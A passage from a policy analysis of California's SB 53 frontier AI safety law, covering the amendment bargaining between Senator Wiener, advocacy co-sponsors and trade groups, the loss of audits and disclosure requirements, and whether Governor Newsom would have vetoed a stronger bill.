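The co-sponsors wrote in the letter that the July 8 text's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", which makes it harder to argue that the text was demanding. They were trying to reassure legislators, so they probably understated how much the bill required, but the wording suggests that they had never expected SB 53 to change much at the most careful companies. They wanted a minimum standard for the other companies, and for the careful ones when they lapsed.

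Encode's Adam Billen made that case at the September hearing. He said many companies had already promised basic safety testing and transparency, and SB 53 would be the first legislation "to actually hold them accountable to those promises". He said the last round of amendments addressed "good faith concerns" about large developers.

Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke only about CalCompute, contrasting Stanford's roughly 300 specialized AI chips with Microsoft's 1.8 million. As she pointed out, this part of the bill had not changed since the committee last voted on it, so she had no concession to explain. Secure AI Project's representative gave only the group's position, because the hearing's rules allowed only the main witnesses to say more.

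The co-sponsors publicly accepted the package as a whole, and one of them defended it. At the hearing, nobody from the three groups defended the loss of the audits or of contractors' protection, though Billen had only two minutes, hardly enough to go through every concession.

Wiener's acceptance means something different because he was the one who could take or refuse amendments. He said he "took" the September 5 amendments on the floor. The earlier round came from the appropriations committee, which can require changes before releasing a bill, so he may have had less choice about losing the audits.

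There is no public record of what the co-sponsors said privately to Wiener or the governor's staff. They may have fought the removal of the audit requirement, accepted it without much objection, or suggested it themselves to save another provision. Their continued support is weak evidence that they approved, because the alternative was to oppose their own bill in the last week of the session.

### The demands that Wiener refused

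In their September letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still wanted at least 60 days to fix violations, more time to investigate incidents, and no responsibility for models that others had modified. They also argued that the whistleblower chapter was unnecessary. The signed law includes none of the changes they wanted and keeps the whistleblower chapter.

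Refusing demands in September was easy because any further amendment would have killed the bill for the year. California's constitution requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a house takes its final vote, and the committee met on the Thursday before the session ended. A better test is whether Wiener resisted demands that the trade groups had already made on July 12, when he had eight weeks to grant them. Three of the four refusals pass that test. The exception is the whistleblower chapter, which the groups wanted to limit in July and did not oppose outright until September.

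The demand about modified models was probably the most important to refuse. The trade groups wanted the bill to say that a developer's obligations don't extend to altered copies of its model. A company that published a frontier model's weights would then have no obligations for a copy that a stranger retrained to remove its safeguards and used to help build a weapon. The groups argued in July that a developer can't be expected to report incidents in a system it doesn't control.

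The point about monitoring is fair, since nobody can watch copies on private computers. But a developer has to report only incidents that it discovers and that pertain to its own models. The groups were right that the law doesn't settle whether a retrained copy still counts as the developer's model.

The law defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and it counts catastrophic risk that arises from deployment. A large developer that releases its weights therefore has to consider what strangers might do to them. A broad exemption, however, would also have given that developer an argument for leaving this risk out of its framework, although the removal of safeguards is one of the main dangers of releasing weights.

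The other refusals mattered less. Developers can amend their incident reports, so they hardly need a longer investigation period. If Wiener had deleted the whistleblower chapter, general whistleblower law would still have covered reports of violations, but the bill would have lost its anonymous internal channel and its protection for safety staff who report a danger that breaks no rule.

### Binding promises without an inspector

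*California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter issue the Center for AI Safety published while Newsom was still deciding whether to sign the bill, called it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The center is a safety organization, and its account is otherwise friendly to the bill. The same issue mentions that dozens of British lawmakers accused Google of violating its AI safety commitments. Those commitments were voluntary, so the lawmakers could do little more than accuse it. Under SB 53, by contrast, the Attorney General can seek a fine if a large frontier developer breaks a commitment in its framework.

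Billen is right that the law makes companies' promises binding, but only those they put in the framework, which covers catastrophic risk. A pledge made to a foreign government or in a speech doesn't become enforceable this way unless the company also writes it into the framework, although a false statement about catastrophic risk can break the law wherever the company makes it.

Critics on the safety side reply that a binding promise does little good if nobody checks it. Their strongest support comes from the Assembly committee's staff, who wrote in July that the bill's goals "will necessarily require third-party verification" and called the result a "holistic" framework that would give "insight and scrutiny" into how companies develop models. In September, staff deleted "holistic" and wrote that the bill would give "some insight and scrutiny". The Center for AI Safety wrote that California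 would need to rely on whistleblowers to find out whether companies comply.

However, the missing audits don't explain why verification is weak in 2026, since the July clause wouldn't have required one before 2030. The lighter disclosure rules have had a more immediate effect. Staff had argued in July that if companies published their danger thresholds, outside experts could test released models against them to check the companies' reports. Those checks need no auditor and could have started in January 2026, but they do need thresholds specific enough to test against and results to compare. The signed law doesn't require companies to publish either. The critics are right that verification is weak, but they should object to the disclosure cuts before the loss of audits.

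### Did industry get what it wanted?

Other observers, including Ars Technica, have concluded that industry got what it wanted. A lot of evidence supports this, including the trade groups' thanks for the changes.

But the trade groups still opposed the bill, and without it their members would have had no such duties. A company that already publishes a safety framework spends little to comply, but SB 53 adds a legal risk if it breaks that framework.

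The claim is more convincing if it refers to what happened after the signing. In his signing statement, quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states and spoke of shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". A blueprint can lead other states to weaken their bills as well as strengthen them. New York later cut the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation to California's figure. That doesn't prove SB 53 was the reason, but it is what one would expect if large companies could now point to SB 53 as the reasonable version.

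Industry critics said the bill still went too far. The trade groups wrote in a September letter that it would impose "significant costs" on responsible developers, but gave no figure. Their best specific complaint was about fines for trivial errors. They didn't press any of this very hard. At the hearing, the Chamber of Commerce's witness said she would keep it brief and referred members to the letter, and the other three associations mostly said they agreed with her.

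The main benefit of the cuts may be milder opposition from the associations. They still formally opposed the bill, but a governor who signed it could expect complaints rather than a campaign against him.

### Would Newsom have vetoed a stronger bill?

The usual defense of the bargain is that a narrower bill avoided a second veto. The legislature was never the obstacle, since by LegiScan's count both houses passed the final text with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a law firm's summary, and the California Legislature's final floor analysis both give the Assembly vote as 45-7 instead of 59-7. The floor analysis notes that the roll call was not yet available, so 45-7 was presumably an early count.) But the legislature hadn't overridden a veto in more than forty years, so a veto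 by Newsom would in practice have been final.

Nobody can know whether Governor Newsom would have signed a different bill. The Center for AI Safety thought he was more likely to sign SB 53 than SB 1047 because SB 53 imposed only transparency requirements and relied on the recommendations of his own working group. Those are good reasons to expect a better outcome than in 2024, but both apply almost as well to the July committee text, which followed the working group more closely.

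Newsom's 2024 veto message does little to explain why he signed SB 53, since the signed version is more open to the message's complaint about size than the July version was. The Center for AI Safety attributed the 2024 veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbyists. If that's right, Newsom's 2025 decision depended less on the bill's text than on how much trouble it would cause him, and almost any cut that calmed the opposition would have helped.

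His staff's part in the September negotiations is the best evidence that some changes were needed, but it doesn't show which ones.

The advocates had to decide whether to accept the trade in early September, before they could know whether Newsom would sign the bill. Once the session ended, he could sign or veto it but not amend it, and he had until October 12. A veto would have meant starting again in 2026, with no law in force until at least 2027. The delay might have been much longer, because Senator Ted Cruz was again proposing to block states from enforcing their own AI rules.

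Some invented numbers illustrate what the argument depends on. Suppose the July committee text was worth 100 to the advocates and the September text 60, and Newsom was 90 percent likely to sign the September text. If a veto meant no law ever, the September text had an expected value of 54, so holding out made sense only if the July text had a better than 54 percent chance of being signed. If a veto instead meant another try worth 30, the September text had an expected value of 57, and holding out made sense above about 39 percent. Under that second assumption, an advocate who thought the September text was worth 80 would have needed about 64 percent.

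Newsom had vetoed the 2024 bill and had not publicly promised to sign this one, so advocates could reasonably doubt that the July text had even odds of becoming law. They could also reasonably hope that it did, since his own experts were on the bill's side. At those odds the bargain looks defensible, though hardly a triumph, and the case for it is stronger the more seriously one took the threat from Congress.

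The calculation treats the bill as all or nothing, but there were at least thirteen cuts, and the threat of a veto can justify only the ones that would have affected Newsom's decision. He plausibly cared about the audits, the $10 million penalty, or the Attorney General's power to decide who was covered, since large companies had reason to fight each of them. It is much harder to believe that he would have vetoed the bill for requiring companies to report stolen models confidentially to his own emergency office, or for letting a freelance tester warn the Attorney General about a possible catastrophe.

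Keeping these provisions would have cost companies very little, and they would have worked from the first day. If the advocates had room to hold out on anything, it was probably these provisions.
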